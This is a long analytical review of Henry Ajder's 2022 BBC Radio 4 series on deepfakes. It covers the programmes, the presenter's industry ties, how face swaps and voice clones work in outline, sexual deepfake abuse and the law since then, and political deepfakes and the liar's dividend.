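# "The Future Will Be Synthesised": Henry Ajder's BBC Radio 4 series on deepfakes and synthetic media

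## The series, its presenter and the terms it used

*The Future Will Be Synthesised* is a documentary series about synthetic media, meaning images, video, audio or text that artificial intelligence has generated or altered, in whole or in part. BBC Radio 4, a national speech station, broadcast it in May 2022 in 14-minute episodes. Henry Ajder, a researcher who had tracked the subject for several years, presented the series, and Flora Carmichael produced it. Most of the series concerns deepfakes, synthetic media that makes a real person appear to do or say something they did not.

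The BBC promoted the series with the question "What do we want the synthetic future to look like?" It aired in May 2022, three months before the release of Stable Diffusion, which let anyone with a decent computer make a picture from a written description, and six months before ChatGPT. At the time, many listeners would have encountered synthetic media only through occasional viral clips, such as the fake Tom Cruise videos that spread on TikTok in 2021.

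### Programmes and dates

The programmes aired at 13:45 on consecutive weekdays. The first, the BBC's *Private Pain* (2022), covered sexual deepfakes and aired on Monday 16 May. Two programmes on politics followed, *Deepfakes for Disinformation* (2022) on Tuesday and *Threat to Democracy?* (2022) on Wednesday. On Thursday 19 May, according to the BBC's schedule (2022), Ajder turned to commerce and creative work in a programme the BBC's Programme Index lists as *Art and Business*.

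| Broadcast | Programme | Main questions | Interviewees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 16 May | *Private Pain: Deepfake Image Abuse* | How did deepfakes begin? What can protect people from malicious uses? | Sam Cole (Vice), Noelle Martin (campaigner), Jesselyn Cook (NBC) |
| Tue 17 May | *Deepfakes for Disinformation* | How convincing were the fake videos of Zelensky and Putin, and how much disruption did they cause? | Kateryna Fedotenko (Ukraine 24), Sam Gregory (Witness), Catherine Bennett (Le Monde/France 24) |
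| Wed 18 May | *Threat to Democracy?* | If anything can be a deepfake, what can people trust? Do deepfakes have good uses in politics? | Sam Gregory (Witness), Nina Schick (author), Victor Riparbelli (Synthesia) |
| Thu 19 May | *Art and Business* | Who is driving commercial and creative use? Should synthetic work carry a label, and who owns it? | The synthetic voice of the YouTuber Vocal Synthesis, Kelsey Farish (media lawyer), Cathy Hackl (metaverse expert), Victor Riparbelli (Synthesia) |

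Radio 4 broadcast an omnibus edition of the series on Friday 10 June at 21:00, which the BBC (2022) lists at 57 minutes. By then the series was also in the feed of *Seriously...*, a BBC podcast of audio documentaries. The podcast directory Podm8 dates its first item there to 20 May 2022. The listing for BBC Radio 4's *The Future Will Be Synthesised* (2022) gives the second item the same date and a running time of 14 minutes 51 seconds.

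The number of programmes is unclear. The BBC's schedule pages name the four in the table, but the podcast feed has five items of about 15 minutes each. Item 3 has the short title "Threat to democracy?", but that programme's description appears under item 4. Item 5 repeats the description of item 1 word for word, and no item has the description of *Art and Business*. Somebody probably pasted the wrong text under item 4, which would then be the Thursday programme, but that would not explain item 5.

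Item 5 could be a fifth programme from Friday 20 May, the day the feed items appeared, or a second copy of the first programme. A companion article on the BBC's website has a passage on health care, which none of the four programme descriptions mentions. That passage might come from a fifth programme, but it could equally be material that never aired. The 57-minute omnibus could hold four 14-minute programmes whole or five with cuts, so its length does not settle the question. If there was a Friday programme, its title, subject and guests are unknown.

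A 2021 podcast interview with Ajder had already used the title, so people searching for the Radio 4 series may find the interview instead.

### What counts as a deepfake

The BBC's companion article, *Six things you need to know about deepfakes*, traces the first half of the word to "deep learning", a type of AI in which an algorithm learns a task from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. The whole word comes from the username "deepfakes", which belonged to someone who posted videos on the discussion site Reddit showing celebrities' faces on the bodies of porn performers. The Vice journalist Sam Cole discovered the videos and wrote about them. The article correctly dates her discovery to 2017, although the description of the first programme gives 2018 as the year she first reported on deepfakes.

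Deepfakes are one type of synthetic media. Synthetic media also includes a tune composed by software or the face of a woman who never existed, neither of which makes a real person appear to say something they didn't. *Making Sense of Deepfakes* (2022), a podcast from the Australian research centre ADM+S, came out a month after the series and made the same distinction, introducing deepfakes as synthetic media in which software replaces faces and voices.

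The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive. The BBC's article counts satire among deepfakes, along with a campaign video in which the parents of Joaquin Oliver, a 17-year-old who died in the Parkland school shooting, used a likeness of their son to call for changes to gun laws. This is a sensible way to use the word, since the same software is used to make satire, memorials and forgeries. But it means that anyone writing about "the harm of deepfakes" needs to specify which ones.

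The BBC used the term more loosely in borderline cases. Its description of the Tuesday programme applies "deepfake" to a television news presenter in a video that circulated in Mali. The presenter was made with software from Synthesia, a company that sells computer-generated presenters who speak scripts written by customers. If the presenter copies a hired actor, the video does show a real person saying something he or she never said, but the actor may well have agreed to be copied without knowing what the script would be. This case doesn't fit the common idea of a deepfake as an unauthorised copy of a famous person.

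The word "deepfake" has also spread beyond video. *Deepfake Defences*, a discussion paper by the British communications regulator Ofcom that followed the Online Safety Act 2023, uses it for audio, video and still images, and reports that generative AI tools have been changing the field.

### How a face swap worked in 2022

The fact-checking charity Full Fact, in *How to spot deepfake videos and AI audio*, distinguishes face swaps, which put one person's face on another in a video, from lip-syncs, which alter only the mouth in a genuine video so that the speaker seems to say something else. The Reddit videos were face swaps. To make one with the free software of the period, a person needed pictures of both the person whose face would appear (an actress, for instance) and the performer already in the video.

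1. The software found the face in each picture, cropped it and turned it to a standard position. Makers typically gathered hundreds or thousands of pictures of each person. Celebrities, with hours of footage online, were therefore the easiest subjects.
2. A neural network practised copying the faces. One part of it, the encoder, squeezed each picture into a short list of numbers, and another part, the decoder, tried to rebuild the picture from the list. The actress and the performer shared one encoder, but each had a separate decoder. After every attempt the software adjusted the network slightly to reduce the difference between the original and the copy.
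3. Over many thousands of attempts a division of labour emerged. The shared encoder had to serve both faces, so its numbers came to describe things that any face has: the direction of the eyes, the opening of the mouth, the angle of the head and the light. Whatever was peculiar to the actress ended up in her decoder.
4. The maker then crossed the wires. The encoder took in a frame of the performer, and the actress's decoder rebuilt it. If *x* is the frame, *E* the encoder and *D* the actress's decoder, the new face is *D*(*E*(*x*)): her features with the performer's expression.
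5. The software pasted the new face back into the frame, matched the skin tone and softened the edge, and did the same for every other frame.

This process changes only the face. The body, gestures and voice still belong to the person in the original video, so a persuasive result depended heavily on finding a good stand-in. The fake Tom Cruise on TikTok was convincing partly because the actor in the original video already looked and sounded like Cruise.

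Making deepfakes was coming to require less skill and equipment. An interviewee in Oxford Sparks' *Why are deep fakes happening?* explained that a MacBook or a decent gaming computer could run a model that somebody else had trained. Training a new one took slightly better equipment, though people could also do it online with fairly clear guides. Phone apps removed the need for users to train a model at all. According to Full Fact, some need only a single image of the person. This is possible because the developer has already trained a general model on many faces, and the image is needed only to specify which face to draw. The series treated this as the most important change, because people no longer had to be famous to become targets once one photograph was enough.

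### How a voice clone worked

Voice cloning means generating new speech in a particular person's voice from recordings of it. In 2022, it usually started with a speech generator that a developer had trained on transcribed recordings of many speakers until it could turn text into natural speech. The person making the clone then supplied recordings of the voice to copy. Some systems continued training the generator on those recordings. Others used a separate network to reduce the recordings to a list of numbers representing the qualities of the voice, and fed the list to the generator along with the text.

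The maker then typed a sentence. The generator produced a spectrogram, a chart of a sound's energy at each frequency over time, and another network, the vocoder, converted the chart into sound. In one variant, an actor spoke the line instead of the maker typing it, and the software changed the actor's voice into the target's while preserving the pace and emotion of the performance.

The amount of recorded speech needed to clone a voice was falling. *Look who's talking*, a separate BBC Radio 4 programme with the Financial Times columnist Elaine Moore, put it at a few minutes. CCAIS's *BBC interview on deepfakes* (2024), which summarises an interview that the voice AI specialist Jennifer Williams gave to the BBC's children's news programme in May 2024, puts it at a few seconds. These figures are not strictly comparable, because a clone that fools somebody on a bad phone line needs less material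 than one that can narrate an audiobook. Still, most people who have never been on the radio have a few seconds of their speech recorded somewhere.

### Henry Ajder and Metaphysic

Ajder built his reputation on research into the misuse of deepfakes. He was the first of four authors named on a 2019 report on the state of deepfakes, which Cambridge Advance Online's *Henry Ajder* lists among his publications. The report was published by Deeptrace, a company that developed tools to detect deepfakes and was later renamed Sensity. According to a biography on Podchaser, he also did research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and at Witness, a human rights organisation that helps people use video as evidence. Ajder had therefore already worked with Sam Gregory of Witness, a guest in two of the four programmes.

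He also wrote *Tracer*, a weekly newsletter on synthetic media, and has advised the European Commission, the House of Lords and the Partnership on AI, according to Jesus College, Cambridge's *The next generation*. The biography also lists the BBC among the organisations he advises but gives no date, so he may have advised it before or after the series.

Ajder also worked in the industry at the time of the broadcasts. Metaphysic, a company that makes software for AI-generated video, promoted the series on its website and described him as "our own Head of Policy and Partnerships". One of its founders, Chris Umé, had created the Tom Cruise videos. The company had also started and sponsored Synthetic Futures, a group that promoted ethical uses of the technology. Ajder led the group, which, according to Jesus College, brought together more than 50 companies and organisations.

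Ajder's job at Metaphysic helped qualify him to present the series. Someone in that position sees what the best tools can do before the public does, hears what customers ask for, and has to think about how a proposed law would work in practice, all of which a researcher who knows only the abuses can easily miss. But Metaphysic sold synthetic media, and it stood to gain if listeners and legislators came to regard abuse as the problem and the technology as respectable. The BBC's companion article ends with a similar view, that deepfakes have great potential as long as people know that what they are seeing is synthetic and nobody uses it to deceive or abuse. Plenty of people with no money at stake agree, and they may be right. A listener would still want to know who employed the presenter, particularly for Thursday's episode on the commercial market, which covered start-ups that let celebrities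 license a synthetic copy of their face or voice.

There is little sign that the job influenced the choice of subjects. The series opened with women whose images strangers had turned into pornography, an unlikely choice if it was meant to flatter the industry, and Ajder had been publishing on misuse since at least 2019. However, the only company executive among the listed guests, Synthesia's Victor Riparbelli, appears in two of the four programmes, and the listings name no one from a trade union or performers' organisation in the programme that raised the question of whether human artists are at risk.

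The BBC's written material does not disclose Ajder's post at Metaphysic, although the company was advertising the connection. The programme pages call him a "synthetic media expert" and the companion article calls him a "deepfakes expert". Rachel Cunliffe's New Statesman review of the first programme does not mention Metaphysic either, and refers to him simply as the presenter. The review is weak evidence about the broadcast, since a reviewer has no particular reason to repeat a job title. Ajder or an announcer could have disclosed the post on air, but it is impossible to tell without a full transcript.

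## Sexual deepfakes: consent, harm and how the series was reviewed

The series opened with sexual deepfakes rather than political ones, although a fake video of Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainian troops to put down their weapons had appeared two months earlier. Deepfakes began as sexual abuse, and Ajder's own research had found that this was still their main use. In its description of the programme, the BBC put the number of victims in the hundreds of thousands. Cunliffe's New Statesman review offered another reason for the order: listeners find it more harrowing to imagine the technology turned on themselves than on world leaders or celebrities.

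### Cole, Martin and Cook

Sam Cole broke the story of deepfakes with *AI-Assisted Fake Porn Is Here* (Cole, 2017), which described a video with the face of Gal Gadot, the star of *Wonder Woman*, on a porn performer's body. The BBC's listing wrongly gives the year as 2018. The article is dated 11 December 2017, and *The Future of Deepfakes and the Decline of Reality*, from 404 Media, which Cole later co-founded, also gives 2017. Writing in Vice, Cole recalled that Reddit users had built an easy-to-use program called FakeApp by mid-January 2018, and that other outlets then took up the story.

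Noelle Martin, an Australian campaigner, told her story in the programme. According to the Australian of the Year Awards' *Noelle Martin*, she discovered at 18 that strangers had taken photographs of her from social media, edited them into pornography and added her name and details of where she lived. She was 24 around the time of her 2019 award, so the abuse began in about 2013, about four years before the Reddit forum existed. The first images must have been made with ordinary photo editing, and they still did her serious harm.

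People told Martin that nothing could be done. She recounted in SBS's *Deepfakes, blackmail and heartbreak* that the perpetrators once offered to take the pictures down if she sent them real nudes within 24 hours. She refused and began to campaign, and her work contributed to new laws in New South Wales in 2017 and at the federal level in 2018. The abuse got worse when she spoke out, and she has never learned who was responsible.

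Jesselyn Cook's part in the programme is harder to reconstruct. The BBC lists her under NBC, but her August 2021 article for HuffPost, *A Powerful New Deepfake Tool Has Digitally Undressed Thousands Of Women*, investigated a nudify service, a website that turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. The site had drawn more than 38 million hits since the start of that year and boasted that no woman in the world was safe from it. Cunliffe quotes a nearly identical boast from the programme, so Ajder was probably discussing the same site.

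The site let users digitally undress one woman for free every two hours. They could pay in cryptocurrency for more, or earn up to 100 extra pictures by persuading others to click on a personal link. Some advertised their links with photographs of colleagues, classmates and former girlfriends. The company hosting the site cut it off after Cook contacted them, but the operators had it running elsewhere within a day. Ajder told her that "the vast majority" of people using such tools wanted to target people they knew.

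### What the 2019 count could see

*The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019) contains the best-known figures on the subject. In June and July 2019 the team found 14,678 deepfake videos online, up from 7,964 the previous December, and classed 96 per cent of them as pornographic. Specialist deepfake pornography sites hosted 13,254 of these, and mainstream porn sites hosted another 802. The four largest specialist sites with viewing figures had attracted about 134 million views. Every pornographic video the team analysed showed a woman.

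The team found the specialist sites through Google searches and links on forums, then used software to list every video on the five largest. On the ten most popular mainstream porn sites, they searched for "deepfake" and recorded the number of results. On YouTube the same search mostly returned videos *about* deepfakes, so they concentrated on channels that specialised in making them. They will have missed harmless deepfakes on other channels, so the 96 per cent figure is probably somewhat too high. But pornography would still make up more than half the total unless they missed more than 13,000 of them.

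Other omissions, by contrast, would lower the total. In IEEE Spectrum's *World's First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*, Ajder said that his team had largely skipped the dark web and had not looked much beyond English-language sites. The team also could not access private messages. The total covers only videos, so it excludes the still images from DeepNude, an app released that June which removed the clothes from photographs of women.

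The most important limitation is that the method was likely to miss victims who were not famous. The team took names from the videos' titles and looked them up in Wikidata, a public database useful for identifying famous people. They concluded that 99 per cent of the women worked in entertainment. A student whose ex-boyfriend had made a video of her would have no entry, and the title might not name her. The count is therefore good evidence that pornography dominated public deepfake videos in 2019, but it reveals little about whether the abuse had reached ordinary women.

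In October 2026 Tech Times UK's *'I Felt Utterly Degraded'* (2026) repeated a claim that 96 per cent of all artificially generated material online is sexually explicit. The figure probably comes from the Deeptrace report. If so, someone has misapplied a 2019 count of deepfake videos to everything AI produces.

### Is lack of consent enough?

The case for treating sexual deepfakes as a serious public problem has three premises:

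1. The harm lies in the lack of consent, so it remains even when every viewer knows that the image is fake.
2. Cheap tools have exposed ordinary women as well as celebrities.
3. Victims have little means of getting the images removed.

Martin came close to making the first point herself in Kingston Courier's *Deepfakes and altered image abuse*, where she called the abuse a "misappropriation of your identity" that takes away a person's self-determination.

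Labelling a sexual deepfake as fake doesn't change the fact that its audience has come to watch a particular woman in a sex scene she never agreed to. Many viewers in 2019 effectively had such a label already, because the specialist sites hosted almost nothing but fakes, and even DeepNude's paid version put a small "fake" mark on its pictures. It seems unlikely that the women on those sites had little to complain about as a result, so deception is probably not the whole harm.

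Labelling a sexual deepfake as fake removes some of the harm, but the deepfake is still abusive. Martin also said that employers, friends and potential partners would see the images and might judge her by them. They would be less likely to do so if they knew the images were fake.

Another weakness of the premise is that many deepfakes made without consent seem fine. Mark Zuckerberg did not agree to appear in *Spectre*, a 2019 art project that used deepfakes of public figures to comment on the collection of personal data, and few people would call him a victim. The sexual content must therefore be part of the explanation. People have an especially strong claim to decide who sees them naked or having sex, and a realistic fake overrides that decision. With this amendment, the premise still holds when a deepfake is labelled.

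The harder case is a man who makes a sexual deepfake of a colleague, looks at it alone and deletes it. She never finds out and nobody thinks less of her. This seems rather like having a fantasy, for which nobody needs permission. The risk that such pictures will spread is a good reason to object in most real cases, since the site Cook investigated created a shareable link for every image, but it is no reason to object when the man really does delete the picture.

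A better reply compares him with a voyeur who hides a camera in a changing room. Most people think the voyeur wrongs a woman even if she never discovers the camera. The comparison is imperfect because the camera records her actual body, while the software generates a fake one. Still, the man has used her likeness in a way she had every reason to refuse. It seems more accurate to call this a wrong than a harm, and it is surely less serious than publishing the picture.

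### From celebrities to everyone else

Sites selling copies of DeepNude charged $1 a photograph in 2019, and prices start at roughly the same level today, according to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026). Realism and convenience have changed more. In 2019 one service needed 250 photographs and two days to make a custom video. By 2021 a single photograph and a few seconds were enough for a convincing nude.

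The institute, a research organisation that studies online harms, found 181 nudify websites with a combined total of more than 40 million unique visitors a month. An earlier Institute for Strategic Dialogue study had found 31 sites with 20.7 million visits in May 2025. The two studies measured traffic differently, so their figures can't be used to calculate growth, but both suggest a large business. Researchers writing for USENIX, an association for computing professionals, found that 19 of the 20 sites they studied explicitly focused on undressing women.

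Tech Times UK also cites a police-commissioned survey in which 7 per cent of respondents said someone had depicted them in a sexual deepfake without their consent. People can report only the fakes they know about, and some may be mistaken. Even so, 7 per cent is too large a share for all the victims to be celebrities.

Deepfake abuse has spread to ordinary women, but famous women are still targets. In *35,000 AI Deepfake Models Found Online*, Mitchell and Boddington (2025) discussed an Oxford Internet Institute study of nearly 35,000 downloadable AI models that could produce deepfake pornography, often of women and celebrities.

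### Cunliffe's objection to the title

Cunliffe reviewed the series in the New Statesman of 25 May 2022. She accepted Ajder's warning that convincing simulations threaten democracy, but Martin's story persuaded her that "the title is wrong" and that listeners were already living in "the synthesised present".

Cunliffe was right that sexual deepfakes were already causing harm. By 2019, deepfake pornography had its own websites, advertisers and custom orders, and Martin had been living with fake images for about nine years when the programme aired. The title suits the rest of the series better, since much of the political and commercial use that Ajder discussed was still experimental. But it also suits sexual deepfakes better than Cunliffe allowed, because the abuse later spread much further.

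### Removal and the law since 2025

The programme left Cunliffe with the impression that victims could do little to get images removed. The law now protects them much better, particularly in Britain. The Online Safety Act 2023 made it a crime to share an intimate deepfake without consent, or to threaten to. Under *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*, it has also been a crime since 6 February 2026 to create such an image of an adult, or to ask someone else to create one. Prosecutors need not show that anybody shared it, so the man with the deepfake of his colleague is now committing an offence. A court can take away the phone or hard drive that holds the picture.

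Parliament had passed the creation offence in 2025, but the government brought it into force only after a scandal over Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Users of the social network X were using Grok to turn photographs of real women into sexualised images. On 12 January 2026, according to a letter from the ministers Hanson and Levitt (2026), the government announced that it would make creating or requesting these images a "priority offence", which places stricter duties on platforms. Another minister signed the regulations three days later. Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* attributes the sudden action to the Grok controversy.

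The UK government has claimed credit for the removal of Grok's function. Grok brought the abuse to a mainstream platform, but it had a famous owner whom ministers could put under pressure, whereas nobody knew who owned the site Cook had investigated.

Since 29 June, it has been an offence under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* to make or supply a tool for creating fake intimate images, with a maximum sentence of three years. The test is whether a reasonable person would think that the defendant was supplying it for that use, and a defendant who took all reasonable steps to prevent non-consensual images has a defence. The offence should cover a site that advertises undressing people in photos, but it is less clear how it applies to a general photo editor that people misuse.

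Other parts of the Act will take longer to have an effect. Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) explains that the Act requires platforms to remove reported images within 48 hours. But DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) notes that only certain provisions began on 29 June, and it is unclear whether the removal duty was one of them or has started since. Court orders forcing offenders to delete images were not yet in force in late August. Ministers can also extend the Online Safety Act to AI services, but by 31 December 2026 they only have to publish draft rules or report on their progress.

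In the United States, the Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes publishing these images a federal crime and, since May 2026, has required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act does not punish somebody who makes an image and keeps it. It also covers only fakes that a reasonable person could not tell from a real picture, so a publisher might argue that a prominent label puts an image outside the criminal offence. The European Union has concentrated on suppliers, and since 2 December 2026 has barred AI systems that lack adequate safeguards against producing such images, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*).

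Enforcement has lagged behind. The British broadcaster Narinder Kaur said she had received at least 20 more deepfakes since finding the first in November 2025. She reported every one to the police, who have not identified any perpetrators. Police can succeed when they have a suspect. After explicit fakes of the former MP Nadine Dorries circulated, officers arrested a man and seized devices containing thousands of images. In Australia, a court fined Anthony Rotondo A$343,500 for sharing deepfakes of well-known women, but the case took almost two years, according to Newsworthy. Martin had warned in The Canberra Times that identifying perpetrators and enforcing the law across borders would be the hard part.

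The evidence on tools is more mixed. On 1 April 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue could reach 163 of the 181 nudify sites on its list from Britain, but that was three months before supplying nudify tools became an offence. Its searches of the Apple and Google app stores found nudify apps in March but none in June. App stores and website hosts can do little about someone who downloads an open model and runs it on a home computer. The new creation offence does apply to that person, but the police can enforce it only if they find the image.

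## Political deepfakes and the denial of real evidence

In the second programme, on Tuesday, Ajder asked what happens when people believe a fake. Much of the third, on Wednesday, was about people who refuse to believe something real because they know fakes exist. Teaching the public to be suspicious helps with the first problem but can make the second worse.

### The Zelensky surrender video

On 2 March 2022, two weeks before the video appeared, the Ukrainian government's Center for Strategic Communication warned that its enemies might be preparing a deepfake of Zelensky announcing his surrender, according to Wired's *A Zelensky Deepfake Was Quickly Defeated. The Next One Might Not Be* (2022). Kateryna Fedotenko, a journalist and presenter at the news channel Ukraine 24, told Ajder that she had passed on the warning a few days before the video came out and had explained to people what a deepfake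 was.

The video, which appeared on Wednesday 16 March and lasted about a minute, seemed to show Zelensky telling his soldiers to lay down their arms. Hackers then broke into Ukraine 24, ran the same message along the channel's news ticker, falsely adding that Zelensky had fled Kyiv, and put a still from the video on its website. Michigan Public's *Deepfake video of Zelenskyy could be 'tip of the iceberg'* (2022) reports that the video itself was briefly on the site. In the programme extracts that Metaphysic published, Fedotenko said that the hackers had also spread a virus through the station's computers.

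The video was a poor fake, and viewers quickly noticed that the accent was off and the face did not match the body. The break-in mattered because the ticker gave the message the authority of a real news channel, which the video lacked.

Minutes after the station posted about the hack, Zelensky released his own video, denying that he had asked anyone to surrender and calling the fake a childish provocation. Facebook, YouTube and Twitter took down copies, but Russian social media continued to boost it. The Texas television station KHOU reported that the various versions had hundreds of thousands of views but little traction. Fedotenko blamed Russia for the operation, though Wired reported at the time that nobody knew who had made the video.

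### Gregory's best case

Sam Gregory, programme director of Witness, told Ajder that the Zelensky deepfake was "almost the best case" of a deepfake used in a conflict. The authorities had warned people about this specific fake, and it was poorly made. Zelensky was trusted, had a huge online following and could deny it in person. The platforms already had rules against deceptive deepfakes, so removing it was an easy decision. Gregory worried that such a clear success would make people complacent.

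He was right to worry, because any of these conditions can fail. Gregory gave Wired the example of a 2021 video from Myanmar, in which a detained former minister appeared to say that he had given cash and gold to Aung San Suu Kyi, the leader the army had overthrown. The military government used the video to accuse her of corruption. The minister's face and voice were distorted, so many journalists and citizens suspected a deepfake, but technical analysis could not determine whether it was one, and the minister could not speak freely about it.

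Zelensky's rebuttal also depended on people believing that the second video was real. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, predicted at the time that some viewers would start to doubt the president's genuine appearances. Benjamin Netanyahu faced a similar problem in March 2026, when he posted a "proof of life" video during the war in Iran while AI was making people doubt what was real, according to a New York Times report cited in the encyclopedia article *Liar's dividend*.

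Advance warnings about deepfakes can also make people more likely to dismiss genuine political videos, as Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow found in two survey experiments reported in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*. Ukraine's warning named one leader and one message, which probably limited this effect. A general warning that any video might be fake helps people much less in deciding which videos to doubt.

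### Satire and deception

The programme also covered a deepfake of Vladimir Putin announcing a peace accord. Gregory explained that it had first appeared in late February 2022, framed as satire. After the Zelensky video came out, people rediscovered it without the satirical framing and argued about whether it was an attempt at disinformation.

This could happen without anyone altering the video. Asking what its maker intended is therefore not enough, because the people who repost it may intend something else or not know that it was a joke. A mark inside the picture would have stayed on the video, while a caption or the name of a comedy account is easily lost.

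The same problem arises under the European Union's AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the Act has required people who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose it, with an exception for evidently artistic or satirical work, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The Putin video may have been evidently satirical where it was first posted, but it plainly wasn't to the people arguing about it in March.

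People sometimes disagree about a deepfake even when they know its context. In a 2025 school board race near Columbus, Ohio, three Republican-endorsed men, who went on to lose, put out AI-generated clips of their three Democratic-backed opponents, all women, saying outrageous things. The New York Times' *The age of artificial intelligence political ads is upon us* describes the argument that followed over whether the clips were dangerous deception or lighthearted fun.

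### The newsreader in Mali

Catherine Bennett, a journalist who worked for France 24, told Ajder about a video shared mainly in Mali. In it, a television presenter claimed that France had paid Malian political parties to support its continued military presence. France was gradually withdrawing its troops at the time, and many Malians were glad to see them go.

Bennett exposed the video with a reverse image search, which found the same presenter in other videos, talking about different things in different languages. The search worked because the presenter was one of Synthesia's computer-generated figures, which many customers could use. It would not have found other videos if the face had been made for this one alone. Bennett thought that people who couldn't read, or who had little experience of digital media, could quite likely be fooled.

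Victor Riparbelli, Synthesia's founder, told Ajder that the company had banned the user 24 hours later, had made its system more sensitive to news content and was building a process to vet such content. He said everything now went through moderation.

The ban was of limited use because people were already sharing the video. Moderation before release is more promising because Synthesia can see every script. But a moderator can spot a racial slur much more easily than a false claim about party funding in Mali, and people Synthesia turns away can use another company's software.

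A later video in the same style fooled a head of state. In December 2025, an AI-generated reporter on a fictitious French channel announced that a colonel had overthrown Emmanuel Macron. Nichol writes in *African leader fooled by fake report of French 'coup'* that a worried African president contacted Macron about it. The video had more than 16 million views before its author removed it. The president's response is better evidence of deception than the view count because an identifiable person believed the report and acted on it, although Macron could easily correct him.

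### Fakes that work without being believed

A fake can do political damage even when people don't find it credible. *Beyond Credibility*, an experiment with 802 participants, used a deepfake, a crude edit and a genuine video taken out of context to attribute the same false message to a politician. Participants rated the deepfake's credibility low, but it still left them with a false belief and a worse opinion of the politician.

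PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a larger experiment from 2021, with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. The American video made Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, seem to sympathise with the rioters who had stormed the Capitol. The videos hurt the politicians' reputations even among viewers who recognised them as fake.

These results weaken the case for relying on labels. They also mean that counting only the people who were fooled understates the effect. But the experimenters measured opinions within days at most, and a slightly lower rating in a survey may not change anyone's vote.

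### The liar's dividend

The BBC's description of Wednesday's programme centred on the "liar's dividend", the advantage people gain by dismissing genuine evidence as fake once the public knows that convincing fakes exist. The term comes from the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron, who wrote about it in a 2018 paper on deepfakes, privacy, democracy and national security. Instead of explaining what he said on tape, a politician can claim that software generated the recording and leave others to prove that it is real. Gregory had made this point about the burden of proof in the week of the Zelensky video.

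Nina Schick, another guest on Wednesday, had set out her position in her book *Deep Fakes and the Infocalypse*. Lifeboat's *Deep fakes are a threat to liberal democracy* summarises an interview with her and reports her fear that deepfakes could undermine liberal democracy and people's privacy. It also covers benefits such as personalised films and video games. The liar's dividend supports her fear for democracy, because citizens who can reject any recording they dislike lose one of the few kinds of evidence that used to settle arguments between political opponents.

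Doubt about whether a video is real can be dangerous even if nobody is lying. In Gabon, a claim that a video of the president looking healthy was a deepfake helped to spur a failed coup in January 2019, more than three years before the series. False alarms about deepfakes had arguably caused a political crisis before any actual deepfake did.

A case from September 2025 had much lower stakes. Someone had filmed a black bag being thrown from a White House window, and an official told Time that a contractor had been doing "regular maintenance". Hours later, Donald Trump said the video was probably AI-generated, as Bennett (2025) reported in *Trump Says Video of Object Tossed Out of Window Was 'Probably A.I.'*. Smith (2025), in *Trump says the video of garbage bags*, noted that Trump also said people blame AI to cover up bad things. He had little to gain from the denial, which suggests how easy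 such denials have become.

The BBC also raised the worry that claims of deepfakery could undermine video evidence in the justice system. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) examines this for the International Criminal Court. If prosecutors present a recording of a commander giving an unlawful order, he can say that somebody cloned his voice. The claim can help him even if the judges do not believe it, because prosecutors may have to find the original file, call an expert and establish who handled the recording. A witness who filmed an atrocity on a phone and then fled may be unable to help them.

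### Do voters reward the lie?

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five online experiments on a total of 15,287 American adults, run between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. All five experiments presented the scandals as text, and two also showed some participants the video.

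In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician, while others read a false claim that the story was fake news or a deepfake. One version stressed how hard it is to know what is true nowadays, and another blamed the politician's opponents. Participants then rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician. The table gives the increase in support compared with silence, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. In this field, an effect of 0.1 counts as small and 0.2 as medium.

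| False claim | Text, four experiments combined | Video, February 2021 | Video, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Nobody can tell what is true" | 0.17 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| "My opponents are behind this" | 0.21 | No clear effect | 0.14 |

The lie worked when the evidence was text. In the first experiment, it cut the share of participants who opposed the politician from about 44 per cent to between 32 and 34 per cent. Even supporters of the other party became less opposed. But it worked in only one of four tests with video, which fits the theory poorly because Chesney and Citron were worried about deepfakes in particular.

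Two details make the result for video less reassuring. The successful test was one of the later ones, and by then the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22 to 8 per cent. It also took place just after the 2022 midterm elections, when partisan feeling was high, so Schiff and colleagues could not tell which change was responsible. All their experiments predate the spread of tools that let anyone generate a realistic video.

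It is less clear that deepfakes have made lying more effective. In another of the experiments, a claim of misinformation earned 0.10 standard deviations more support than an apology, but only 0.06 more than a plain denial, a difference that could easily be chance. Politicians have always been able to say "I never said that," so the liar's dividend may predate deepfakes.

*Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) did find a clear benefit for politicians who falsely called a real video a deepfake. In early 2024, 182 people in Germany watched a genuine clip of one of two American politicians slurring a speech, presented with an allegation of drunkenness. They then read either a false claim that the clip was a deepfake or an apology. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the politicians scored 4.39 and 4.07 after the false claim, and 2.97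 and 3.01 after the apology.

The gap is large, but it may overstate the benefit of lying, because an apology for being drunk at work confirms the allegation and could itself have lowered the ratings. Without a group that saw no response, the study cannot show whether lying worked better than silence. Participants who read the lie were more likely to judge the clip manipulated, but this accounted for only about a sixth of the difference in ratings. The study's choice of clips is its better contribution. Grohmann and colleagues point out that half the videos in the American experiments were somewhat familiar to participants, which may have made them harder to disbelieve.

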